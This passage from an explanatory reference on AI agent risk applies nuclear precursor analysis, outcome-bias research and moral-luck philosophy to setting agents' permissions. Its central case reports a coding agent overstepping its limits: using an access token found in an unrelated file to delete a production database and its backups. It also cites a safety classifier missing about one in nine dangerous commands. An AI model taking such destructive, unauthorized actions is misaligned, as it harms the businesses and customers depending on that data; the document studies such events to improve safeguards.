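The Bureau of Transportation Statistics makes a similar distinction in its US figures on near midair collisions. It classes a case as critical when chance prevented the collision, and separately counts cases that would probably have ended in a collision if neither pilot had acted.

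One block is weak evidence that a safeguard works. Starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior, the sandbox would need 98 blocks and no failures before its estimated failure rate fell to 1%. The company can test this itself by sending the sandbox a hundred forbidden commands, rather than waiting for the agent to attempt them.

A measured failure rate also helps the company estimate how much a safeguard has missed. In Anthropic's test, the classifier that supervises Claude Code let through about one in nine dangerous commands. If commands in ordinary use resemble those in the test, about one dangerous command probably got through for every eight blocks in the log.

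### Learning from one event

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, examine how organizations learn from history when there are few events to study. An organization needs its members to agree on what an event meant and to interpret it correctly. March and colleagues caution that the methods they observed guarantee neither agreement nor valid knowledge.

The manager and the administrator could easily run into this problem. After the same deletion, one estimate rises nearly fivefold and the other falls slightly, though nobody has made an arithmetical mistake. They could agree quickly by splitting the difference or deferring to whoever is more senior, but it would be more useful to ask where the manager got "one in 10,000". If it came from the vendor's advertising, the company should give it less weight than a figure from its own tests.

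A single event can also supply several observations. The National Academy of Engineering explains that March and colleagues use "small histories" to mean fragments of what an organization would experience in a real accident. One wrong deletion counts only once toward r, but by reconstructing it the company can also learn whether the backup opens and how long employees take to notice a missing folder. It would otherwise have to learn both from a harm event.

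The Academy calls this decomposition and quotes the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong on its advantages: different people can estimate the parts with different methods, and an error in one part may offset an error in another. The Academy concedes that the resulting model can still be wrong about which further failures would turn a near miss into an accident.

### How nuclear regulators measure near misses

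The nuclear industry has very few meltdowns to learn from, so it has had to learn from near misses systematically. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. Sattison (2004) reports in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that the program's first study reviewed about 19,400 reports from power plants and found 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979. The program uses "precursor" for a whole event or condition that could form part of an accident, so the term overlaps with what this reference calls a near miss.

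Analysts assess an event with an event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of cooling water, and branches each time a safety function could work or fail. Every path ends either safely or in damage to the reactor core. Analysts map the failures that occurred onto these paths (NRC, 1999). They take those failures as given and assign probabilities to the further failures that would have led to core damage. The conditional core damage probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage.

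This is the nuclear counterpart of h, and analysts calculate it from a model instead of from the outcome. The storage company could do the same with a small event tree. It would treat the wrong deletion as certain but set the chance that a folder holds files at 0.9, even though this one was empty. If one folder in ten has no usable backup, and backups are equally common among full and empty folders, h is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%.

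The estimated risk can be high even when the outcome is good, as in the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant. The reactor core survived, partly because workers improvised repairs with spare parts that nobody had required the plant to stock. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated in 1982 that another fire disabling the same equipment would have a 39% chance of causing core damage.

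Some faults, such as a backup pump that has been out of order for a month, are discovered before anything has gone wrong. Analysts calculate how much such a fault increased the probability of core damage while it lasted. The storage company could make the same kind of calculation for a credential that gave its agent too much access for three weeks, even if the agent never misused it.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets out thresholds for both measures. In general, an event counts as a precursor at one in a million, an important precursor at one in 10,000, and a significant precursor at one in 1,000. Plants report far more events than analysts can study in detail, so a first screening removes about 85% of the reports, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). A storage company would need much looser thresholds, because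 losing a folder does far less harm than a meltdown, but it could likewise reserve detailed study for errors with a high h.

Weighting events in this way matters more than counting them. Sattison lists 63 precursors for 1985, with conditional probabilities ranging from below one in 100 million to above one in 100. The most serious carried at least as much risk as 10,000 events at the one-in-a-million threshold. The simplest way to combine events is to add their conditional probabilities and divide by the operating time. If an agent made three errors in 2,000 tasks, with chances of harm of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the estimate would be 0.61 / 2,000, or about one harm event in 3,300 tasks. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares this estimator with three others, including one by Bier. Johnson and Rasmuson (1996) develop a Bayesian version in *The US NRC's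 accident sequence precursor program*.

Sattison also thinks the program focused too much on conditional probabilities. After Three Mile Island, the pressing question was how close other plants had come to a meltdown. Sattison would rank precursors by frequency as well, because frequent precursors reveal weaknesses in the plants, while those with a high conditional probability show where protection is thin. In the storage example, the company needs both rankings, by frequency (r) and by conditional probability (h).

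The method depends on a good model of how accidents happen, and nobody has one for AI agents as good as the nuclear industry's. An event that doesn't fit the model is therefore especially informative. *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems* treats a mismatch between the model and a real anomaly as an early sign of underestimated risk. If the storage company's event tree has no branch for an agent that deletes the backups too, and the agent tries to do that, the company has to add the branch rather than just adjust the existing numbers.

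### Errors that nobody counted

The calculation for the storage company assumed one error in 500 tasks because an employee noticed one. Suppose a search of the log finds three more wrong deletions, all of folders containing files whose backups have expired. The administrator's estimate of r rises to 5/1,500, or 0.0033. With three harmful errors and one harmless one, h rises to two thirds. The total risk is now 0.0022, five times the estimate based on the single deletion, and a larger change than any choice of prior makes in this example.

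Aviation has long had the same problem. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes a near miss over New York's La Guardia Airport that controllers did not report because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error. The number of voluntary reports also depends on people's incentives to file them, so a change in the number may not reflect a change in safety. Tamuz finds that automatic monitoring gives more reliable counts, but that voluntary reports often explain more about why something went wrong. The storage company can use its log for the count and ask employees for explanations.

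People are also more likely to report a loss than a lucky escape. Suppose the agent makes ten errors, five of them harmful, and employees report every harmful error but only one of the harmless ones. The company sees six errors instead of ten, so its estimate of r is too low. Five of those six did damage, so its estimate of h is too high. The two inaccuracies cancel when the company multiplies r by h. But it would believe that the agent's errors are rarer and more often harmful than they are, and might invest in backups while neglecting the vague instructions that cause the errors.

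### Which cases to count together

An agent's error rate depends on which cases are counted, a group statisticians call the reference class. Suppose an agent makes one error in 500 tasks, a rate of 0.2%. If the error was a folder deletion and the agent deleted only 40 folders, the error rate for deletions is 2.5%. If that folder was one of only four with "old" in their names, the rate for deleting such folders is 25%.

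These figures are consistent, but they lead to different predictions when the agent's work changes. If the company moves the agent to a cleanup project where every task involves deleting a folder, the rate per task will underestimate the risk by a factor of 12.5. The precursor is the best guide to which class of actions to count. This agent deleted a folder because of its name, so the company should count deletions and leave out tasks such as renaming photographs, where the error could not have occurred.

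A narrower class fits the case better but contains less evidence. Sattison describes the same trade-off for reactors, where a model too specific to one plant has too little data and one that is too generic yields few insights. The NRC's program began with two sets of event trees for two reactor designs, then divided the plants into classes. By the time it analyzed the events of 1994, it was using 75 plant-specific models for more than 100 reactors.

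A company can also pool its data partially. *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis of major accidents* (Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri, 2014) uses a hierarchical Bayesian method, which gives each group its own rate but assumes that the rates are related. When a group has little data, its estimate stays close to the overall average. As the group's record grows, the estimate depends more on that record. The storage company could treat folders named "old" this way, so that one error in four deletions would raise their estimated error rate without setting it at 25%.

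### New versions and many copies

An agent's record belongs to a specific model with specific instructions and tools. When the provider replaces the model, the old record is still relevant, but nobody knows by how much. The company can express this doubt by shrinking the old counts. The administrator's distribution after the deletion was Beta(2, 1,498). If the company gives the old model's record one fifth of its former weight, the distribution becomes Beta(0.4, 299.6). The average is still 0.00133, but one error on the new model's first task would raise it to 0.0047, compared with 0.0020 at full weight. Clean tasks would also lower the average faster, which matters when the company considers restoring a permission.

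How much weight to give the old model's record is a judgment, and rerunning the original task in a sandbox with the new model can inform it. If the new model deletes full folders as the old one did, the old record should count at close to full weight.

Changes in how the company keeps its records can also look like changes in the agent. The NRC's program revised its screening rules and risk models so often that Sattison considers it inappropriate to read overall risk trends from the program's reports. If the storage company improves its logging the same week it installs a new model, a rise in recorded errors could come from either change. Rerunning a sample of old tasks with both models under the new logging would help the company tell which.

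Suppose the company runs 50 copies of the agent, all with the same model and instructions. If one copy misreads a folder's name, the company should revise its estimate of risk for all 50, because they would probably respond to the same folder in much the same way. A manager who saw one of 50 employees make the same mistake would learn mainly about that employee.

Shared flaws can also cause many failures at once. Suppose each of the 50 copies has a 1% chance of deleting a wrong folder today. The expected number of wrong deletions is 0.5 whether or not the copies fail independently. If they fail independently, the chance that all 50 fail on the same day is practically zero. But if a single trigger, such as a new naming scheme for archived projects, causes every failure, there is a 1% chance that all 50 fail together. That could be much worse than 50 errors on separate days, because employees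 who can restore one folder before anyone needs it may not be able to restore 50 in time.

The log can help distinguish the two cases. As the National Academy of Engineering notes, failures with a common cause occur together more often than a model that assumes independence would predict. Two copies that misread similar folder names in the same week are a warning of a common cause, even if both folders were empty. Clean records can also mislead when tasks are not independent. If the 499 successful tasks were nearly identical, they count as far fewer than 499 separate tests, and the company should add a smaller number to b.

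## Whether a harmless error should count as much as a harmful one

Suppose two companies run the same agent with the same permissions. At one, the agent mistakes an empty folder for test data and deletes it. At the other, it makes the same mistake with a folder of customer invoices. The company that lost its invoices will probably stop the agent from deleting anything, while the other may change nothing. Is there a good reason for them to respond differently?

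The argument that there isn't runs as follows:

1. A permission controls what an agent can do in future, so a company should set it according to what the agent is likely to do.
2. Both errors came from the same disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances.
3. Only luck made the results differ.
4. Both companies should therefore make the same change to the agent's permissions, or both make none.

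The conclusion doesn't tell either company to tighten. It could equally mean that the company with the lost invoices is overreacting.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests changes. According to founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete volumes. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

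Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the deletion erased them too, and the latest backup Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion directly harmed both the company and its customers.

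If PocketOS had also kept an hourly copy of the database with another provider, the agent would still have found the token and deleted the volume in nine seconds. But Crane would have restored the copy that evening, and the rental businesses would have opened as usual on Saturday. The incident would then have been a stopped near miss, even though the agent behaved exactly as it did in reality.

Even the real outcome changed after the event, because Railway had recovered the data by Monday, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). If the size of the loss determined how far to trust the agent, Crane should have trusted it more on Monday than on Saturday, although the agent played no part in the recovery.

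### Are permissions only about the future?

In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis examined the same problem in criminal law. Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, with equal malice and effort. Dee hits and Dum misses, so the law punishes Dee for murder and gives Dum a short prison sentence. Yet Dee and Dum look alike under each purpose of punishment that Lewis considers: giving people what they deserve, expressing abhorrence, deterring crime and defending the public.

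Of these purposes, defense applies most easily to agents. A company narrows an agent's access to prevent the next wrong deletion. It can revoke a token without settling the hard question of whether an agent can deserve anything, and it doesn't need to deter the agent from using a token it can take away. Deterrence may still work on people, since a vendor that loses customers over its agent's mistakes has a reason to build better controls.

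Lewis notes in his discussion of deterrence that nobody can deter successful attempts separately from other attempts, because a person who attempts a crime makes no separate choice about whether to succeed. Similarly, a company setting an agent's permissions can't forbid only the mistaken deletions that will turn out to matter, because an approval prompt has to appear before anyone knows the outcome.

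After a publicized loss, a company may restrict its agent partly to show customers that it takes the matter seriously. Lewis considers a similar defense of punishing only successful killers severely, that doing so appeases angry gods or an angry public. He replies that appeasement may be prudent but doesn't make the practice just. Reassuring customers is a legitimate aim, but it differs from reducing risk, and a company that restricts only the agent in the news may leave an equally dangerous one unrestricted.

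### Is the disposition really the same?

In the imagined version of the PocketOS deletion, the agent's disposition is the same by assumption, but with two real events, somebody has to find out whether it was.

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost production data through the same command. antjanlaban (2026) explains in *Postgress volume lost* that two volumes shared one location, which kept the database from starting, and the customer deleted the wrong one. The events leading up to the two deletions differed. The customer confused two volumes during a deliberate repair, whereas the PocketOS agent went looking for a credential that nobody had given it for the task. Clearer labels might have prevented the customer's mistake, but they wouldn't keep an agent away from a token in an unrelated file.

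The two events did reveal the same weakness at Railway. Its dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface deleted volumes immediately, as an employee told the customer who had lost the data. Railway extended the 48-hour window to the interface only after the PocketOS deletion, which Mahmoud Abdelwahab describes for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The earlier loss had already given Railway the same reason to make the change.

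Harm can also be evidence about the disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls this the epistemic argument. We rarely know how committed someone was to a plan, and success is some sign that they were serious. Lewis grants that wholehearted attempts succeed more often than halfhearted ones, but he considers success far too unreliable a sign to punish people by. He points out that even if old criminals tended to be more wholehearted than young ones, it wouldn't be just to punish them according to their age.

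Extensive damage might suggest that an agent ran many destructive commands or ignored warnings. A company that has the log can check this directly. The damage deserves more weight as evidence when the log is missing, but PocketOS's losses would still be a poor guide to what the agent did, because a single command caused them all.

An agent may also have a clean record only because it never had the opportunity to do harm. The philosopher Thomas Nagel called luck in the situations a person faces "circumstantial luck." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Zimmerman argues that someone who would freely have done wrong in another situation is as blameworthy as someone who did it, even if there is no particular act to blame them for. Critics object that there may be no fact about what a person would have done, and that blaming people on this basis seems to go too far.

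Zimmerman's reasoning is much easier to accept for permissions. Another company using the same agent can leave a dummy token in a test environment, give the agent a task it can't complete with its own credentials, and count how often it uses the token. If the agent uses it in 3 of 100 runs, the company has a reason to remove real tokens from its files, even though its agent has never deleted anything important.

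### What if a backup made the difference?

According to *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026), the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that explanation is right, the deletion would have been a near miss by chance had the volume held only staging data, and the agent would have shown the same readiness to delete without checking.

Somebody has to set up and pay for an hourly copy with another provider, so having one isn't luck in the same sense. But the agent didn't check for a copy in either version, so the agent deserves no credit for it. The third premise should instead be that nothing about the agent made the results differ.

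The conclusion no longer follows with that change, because a lasting backup would also reduce the damage from the next error. The imagined PocketOS could therefore reasonably give its agent more freedom than the real one. But because of the backup, it could reasonably have done so on Thursday, before anything went wrong.

Now suppose there was no hourly backup, but an engineer had happened to copy the database that afternoon for an unrelated test. Crane could again restore everything by evening. Nobody could count on such a copy next time, so PocketOS should set the agent's permissions as if the data had been lost.

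A narrower version of equal treatment is defensible. If two errors reveal the same disposition, and the same protections will be in place next time, they should lead to the same permissions regardless of the damage each caused.

### Blame and permission

Many people would still feel that the agent in the real case did something worse. Nagel and Bernard Williams made this reaction a central problem in ethics, called moral luck. It seems unfair to judge people for things they can't control, but we do it constantly. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of two otherwise careful drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, but only one car has a child in its path. Most people would blame that driver more, although neither driver controlled where the child was. Nagel called this resultant luck, or luck in how things turn out.

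He doubted that the problem had a solution, because anyone who discounts luck in results should also discount luck in circumstances, character and upbringing, which leaves hardly anything to blame a person for.

Permissions avoid this difficulty because withdrawing one doesn't require finding fault. Someone with an undiagnosed seizure disorder is not to blame for losing control of a car, but still shouldn't drive. Likewise, an agent doesn't control its training, but a company can still restrict the agent. Blame can also be appropriate when no restriction is needed. An engineer who left a powerful token in a file may deserve criticism, even if the company has since replaced it with tokens that expire within the hour.

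Lewis's attempt to justify unequal punishment shows how much the two questions differ. He suggests that the law works like a hidden lottery. Dee and Dum each expose a victim to a risk of death, and each receives the same risk in return. The result of the shot also decides the lottery, so an attacker whose victim dies loses and faces execution. Lewis suspects that this arrangement is unjust, though he can't explain why.

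A lottery of this kind fails for agents for a simpler reason, which doesn't depend on fairness to the copies. If a company restricts only the copy of an agent whose mistake did damage, every other copy can still make the same mistake, so the company has barely reduced its risk.

### What people owe after harm

Harm creates obligations that a near miss doesn't. Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel something a bystander wouldn't, and perhaps to want to make amends. Williams called this agent-regret. Susan Wolf goes further and calls it a virtue to take responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even beyond what justice requires.

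These ideas apply to the people and companies behind the agent. Someone had to help the rental businesses reconstruct their bookings, explain what had happened and perhaps compensate them. In the version with a separate backup, no bookings needed rebuilding, but PocketOS might still have owed its customers an explanation because a single token could have erased their records. Lewis makes a similar distinction in a footnote, where Dee violates the victim's right not to be harmed and the right not to be endangered, while Dum violates only the right not to be endangered.

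Philosophers disagree about whether harm increases blame. Zimmerman separates what someone is responsible for from how responsible they are, so a driver who hits a child is responsible for more things than an equally careless driver who hits no one, but not to a greater degree. Michael Moore argues that once we accept that people should blame themselves more for causing greater harm, we have no good reason to deny moral luck. Even if Moore is right, blaming someone more for a past event doesn't make the next one more likely.

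An obligation to customers can still affect permissions indirectly. Suppose PocketOS had promised the rental businesses that no agent would change production data without a person's approval. It should keep that promise even if the risk alone wouldn't justify the interruptions. A company that had a near miss and promised nothing wouldn't have this reason to require approval.

### Learning from the harm itself

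A loss is evidence of how often errors do damage, and it can also show a company how bad the damage could be. After Crane restored the old backup, some recent customers were missing from the PocketOS database but still existed in the payment system, which kept charging them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix. If an hourly copy had been available, PocketOS might never have discovered that problem.

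This is a good reason to revise the estimated harm from a deletion, but it isn't specific to the agent that caused the loss. Any company that bills customers through a separate payment system can use the same information, even if its own agent has had only a near miss. The company can also investigate on its own by restoring an old backup in a test environment and listing the records that no longer match.

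### Possible, close and likely

If harmless errors count, it is hard to say which ones shouldn't. Almost any mistake could have caused harm through some chain of events, and a company that tightened its agents' permissions after every one would end up approving every action by hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henning Jensen raised a related worry about people. Everyone takes some risks, he argued, and blaming everyone for them would demand so much care that people could hardly function as moral agents.

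Claims that an error "could have" caused harm need to be more precise. Harm is possible if some course of events leads to it, close if little would have had to be different for it to happen, and likely if errors of that kind often cause it.

After the PocketOS deletion, John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo warned that an agent in charge of a building's controls might have killed people by locking them in and overheating the rooms. Some agent could do that, but the PocketOS token controlled a cloud hosting account. A great deal would have had to be different for the PocketOS agent to kill anyone this way, so Gallagher's scenario gives PocketOS no extra reason to restrict its coding agent.

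Closeness and likelihood are harder to separate. On the standard, probabilistic account of risk, a bad event is riskier the more probable it is. Duncan Pritchard's *Risk* (2015) proposes a modal account instead, meaning one based on what is possible. On this account, a bad event is riskier the less the world would have to change for it to happen.

The two accounts usually agree, because improbable events tend to require many things to be different. Lotteries are an exception. Pritchard (2022), in *In defence of the modal account of legal risk*, imagines a lottery that everyone must enter and whose winner dies horribly. Each person's chance of dying is tiny, but Pritchard considers everyone to be at high risk because only a few colored balls need to fall differently for any given person to win.

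Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, tested a pair of Pritchard's examples on 105 people. In one, a bomb explodes if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery. In the other, it explodes only if three far-fetched things happen: the weakest horse in a famous race wins by a huge margin, a weak football team beats a top one by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a sentence in Polish during her next speech. In both examples, the chance of an explosion is one in 14 million. Pritchard thinks the lottery bomb is clearly riskier. Participants tended to prefer the other bomb, but most judged the two risks equal. Ebert and colleagues suggest that the preference may have other causes, such as the lottery result being easier to imagine.

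In an agent's version of the lottery, a cleanup agent works among 10,000 folders. One holds the company's only payroll records, and the rest are disposable copies. When the agent deletes a folder by mistake, it is equally likely to delete any of them. On the modal account, every mistaken deletion of a copy is a close call, because the agent only had to pick a different folder to lose the payroll records. On the probabilistic account, each mistake has a one in 10,000 chance of losing them.

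If the agent makes 20 such mistakes a day, the company should expect to lose the payroll about once every 500 days. If it makes one a month, the expected wait is more than 800 years. The payroll is equally close to destruction at each mistake in both cases, so closeness can't tell the company which agent needs an approval prompt. (In either case it should move the payroll somewhere else, which costs almost nothing.)

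Measuring risk by closeness also fails to capture how small risks add up. Ebert and colleagues point out that, on the modal account, the risk that at least one of several things will happen is only as high as the highest of the separate risks. But if ten independent faults each have a 1% chance of leading an agent to destroy a database in a given year, the chance that at least one will do so is about 9.6%. A company that approved ten permissions one at a time, because each looked safe, would miss the combined risk.

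The modal account also implies that anything that happens was at maximum risk of happening, because no possible world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. The real loss at PocketOS would then count as riskier than the imagined near miss simply because it occurred, so the account would not treat the two equally. Pritchard responds by distinguishing the actual risk from the best judgment someone can make of it with limited information, and says decisions should rest on that judgment. Marco Grossi, in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, accepts the odd consequence but recommends keeping the probabilistic notion of risk alongside the modal one. Di Yang argues that modal accounts of luck reduce to probability.

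The manuscript *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* makes the strongest case against using closeness to make decisions. If two risks are equally probable and equally bad, but one is more remote, the modal account ranks the remote one lower. It could still rank that risk lower if it were slightly worse, and someone who followed the ranking would then keep choosing the worse option. A company that sets hundreds of permissions this way would eventually be worse off.

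Closeness is still useful for deciding which events to investigate. OSHA's "slight shift" test for near misses measures it, and Pritchard uses it to explain why a nuclear plant needs a second safety system even when the first rarely fails. If only one thing prevented harm, the company should find out how dependable it was. The agent's permission should then depend on how likely harm is and how bad it would be.

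### Which features should change the response

The table applies this to features of the PocketOS deletion and its variants.

| Feature of the event | Should it affect the agent's permissions? |
|---|---|
| The agent used a credential that nobody gave it for the task | Yes, because it could do so again with another credential |
| The agent checked what it was deleting and had good reason to think it disposable | Yes, because an agent that checks is less likely to repeat the error |
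| A separate backup exists and will still exist next time | Yes, because the next deletion would do less damage |
| Someone happened to have a copy | No, because nobody can rely on it |
| Similar errors usually destroy something valuable | Yes, whatever this one destroyed |
| The provider recovered the data days later | Only if the company can count on such a recovery again |
| Customers suffered losses | Not in itself, but someone owes them repair and an explanation |
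| The company promised customers a restriction | Yes, for as long as the promise holds |
| The event made the news | No |
| The agent wrote an apology | No, because an apology doesn't show that it will act differently |

These answers concern lasting changes. People can pause the agent after either kind of event while they find out what happened. After a harm event, they have an additional reason to keep it paused because, as Abdelwahab observes, an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it. An agent with access to the only remaining backup shouldn't be working while somebody is trying to restore that backup.

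## Why errors that did no damage are judged too kindly

Two companies whose agents make the same error will probably respond differently if only one of them loses anything. Most people judge a decision partly by its result, and escaping harm by luck can make them more comfortable with the danger. Both tendencies would lead the storage company to do too little about its empty folder.

### Outcome bias

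Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision maker knew at the time. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) is the standard demonstration. In one of its cases, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Students rated this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, even though the physician faced the same 8% risk in both versions.

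Baron and Hershey ran five experiments of this kind.

| Participants | What they judged | Effect of a good outcome compared with a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.70 points higher |
| 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0 points higher, depending on the type of case |
| 40 | Gambles for money, from −30 to 30 | 9.9 points higher |
| 29 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30, and the physician's future competence, from 0 to 100 | 2.9 points higher for the decision and 3.4 for competence |
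| 111 | Whether to let another student decide for them | More willing after wins, less willing after losses |

The experiment with 111 students is the closest to a decision about permissions, because it measured delegation. The students, from Baron's class on decision making, imagined that a classmate would draw cards on behalf of both of them. A red card would win each of them $20 and a black card nothing. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other had an unknown mixture. The classmate drew once from each deck and either won both times or lost both times. The students said how willing they were to let a classmate choose for them before the draws and again afterward. After two wins, 18 of 56 became more willing and one became less willing. After two losses, 5 of 55 became more willing and 20 became less willing.

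Some participants even rewarded the worse decision. When the classmate drew from the unknown deck first, a winning red card was a reason to stay with that deck, and a losing black card was a reason to leave it. The classmate always switched, which was sensible only after a loss. Participants still tended to trust the classmate more after a win and less after a loss.

Baron and Hershey suggest several causes. Bad results often come from bad decisions, so people learn a rule that usually works and then apply it where it doesn't. A death on the operating table also draws attention to the arguments against operating. The experiments partly supported this explanation, but only for some types of decision. Some people also treat luck as a lasting trait. One participant thought a successful operation showed the physician "has good luck with his decisions". A manager who thinks this way would see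 an agent with three lucky escapes as safe.

The original samples were small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, which repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. They preregistered the study, recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. Each person read only one version, so nobody could compare the two. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. The effect sizes are 1.10 and 0.77 in Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual answers. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large.

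### What the ratings mean

The 692 people may not all have been making a mistake. On average, every group in the replication said that the outcome should count when evaluating a decision, with scores above 4 on a five-point scale. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, point out that "decision" can mean either the process of choosing or the whole event, including its result. Someone who enjoys a restaurant meal may call it "a good decision to have the fish" without claiming to have reasoned well. A participant who uses the word this way isn't making a mistake by counting the outcome when rating the surgeon's decision.

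This ambiguity probably explains only part of the effect. In the study by Aiyer and colleagues, the 44 participants who thought the outcome should not count still rated the successful decision higher, at 1.71 against 0.96. The group is small, so the effect of 0.64 is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). The card experiment also avoids this ambiguity, because its participants said whom they would trust next time, not whether a decision was good.

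The surgery studies also had no group that read the case without an outcome, so they don't show whether success raises people's opinion or failure lowers it. The storage company needs to know which, because if only failure changes opinions, people judge harmful errors too harshly and harmless ones about right. The card experiment did have a baseline, and opinions moved in both directions from it.

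A bypass operation is a defensible gamble, but an agent that deletes the wrong folder has done something it shouldn't have. *No harm, no foul*, by Gino, Moore and Bazerman, is closer to the agent's case because its six studies concern ethically questionable behavior. It reports that people condemned the same behavior more when it happened to end badly. The blog Overcoming Bias quotes the summary of a two-study version, in which participants read short stories about such behavior with either a good or a bad ending. After a bad ending, they called the behavior less ethical and more blameworthy, and wanted harsher punishment.

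These results need independent support, because a later paper with two of the same authors has not held up. In *Nameless + harmless = blameless* (2010), Gino, Shu and Bazerman studied how ethical judgments depend on harm and on whether the victim is identifiable. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm the original result in its main preregistered analysis. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers, Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he no longer stands by the 2010 paper's claims. This doesn't refute *No harm, no foul*, which is a separate set of studies, but other people's work is safer support for the general finding. Nobes et al. (2023) cite eleven studies in which outcomes strongly affected moral judgments, only one of which is the disowned paper.

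### Basketball coaches after close games

Professional basketball coaches have strong reasons to judge their own decisions well, and their decisions are on record. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) examines how they change strategy after wins and losses. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price writes that the data covered more than 20,000 NBA games and that coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win.

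A coach can learn almost nothing about a team from whether it won or lost a close game. Teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one point had nearly identical records in the five games before and after. Coaches also reacted to luck. They were about half a percentage point more likely to change the starters when opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, although coaches have practically no influence over how well the other team shoots.

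Platt told BYU News, his university's news service, that narrow losers overreact and narrow winners become complacent. The economists estimated that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season. The narrow winners are the better comparison for a company after a near miss. A coach who wins by a point despite a weakness in the line-up tends not to fix it.

The pattern appears in several leagues. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011) reported it among professional football coaches in an earlier version of the paper. *Replication* (2023), a later article on the same question, confirms it for the NBA and NFL and also finds it in women's professional basketball and college basketball. The bias has weakened over time in some of these data, so experienced professionals may be able to unlearn it.

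### How people respond to near misses

The surgery studies don't show whether people judge harmless errors too kindly or harmful ones too harshly. To address this, Dillon and Tinsley added a near miss as a third outcome. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both differently from the one who failed.

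Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether a near miss changes what people do. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided how much risk to take with its wheels. In one experiment, two groups received the same data on past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about a near miss (*Electronic Companion*, 2008). People with the near-miss information chose the riskier option more often because they felt safer.

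Later experiments studied natural disasters. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that information about earlier near misses can lower people's sense of danger when it shouldn't. *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) reports that people who had experienced a near miss with flood damage chose less flood insurance than people who hadn't. This was true of both the general public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters.

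A near miss doesn't always reassure people, however. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, told participants about a hurricane threat. Those who learned of an earlier near miss with no visible harm were less likely to protect themselves than those who learned nothing about earlier storms or those who learned of a near miss with conspicuous negative details. Near misses seem to reassure people only when nothing reminds them of what could have happened.

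Tinsley and colleagues tested this by varying how people interpreted the event. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened did more to protect themselves. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water.

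The storage company could accurately report that "the agent deleted an old folder and no data was lost" or that "the agent deleted a folder without looking inside, and 180 of the 200 folders it could have picked contained files." An employee who reads only the first description will probably see no reason to act.

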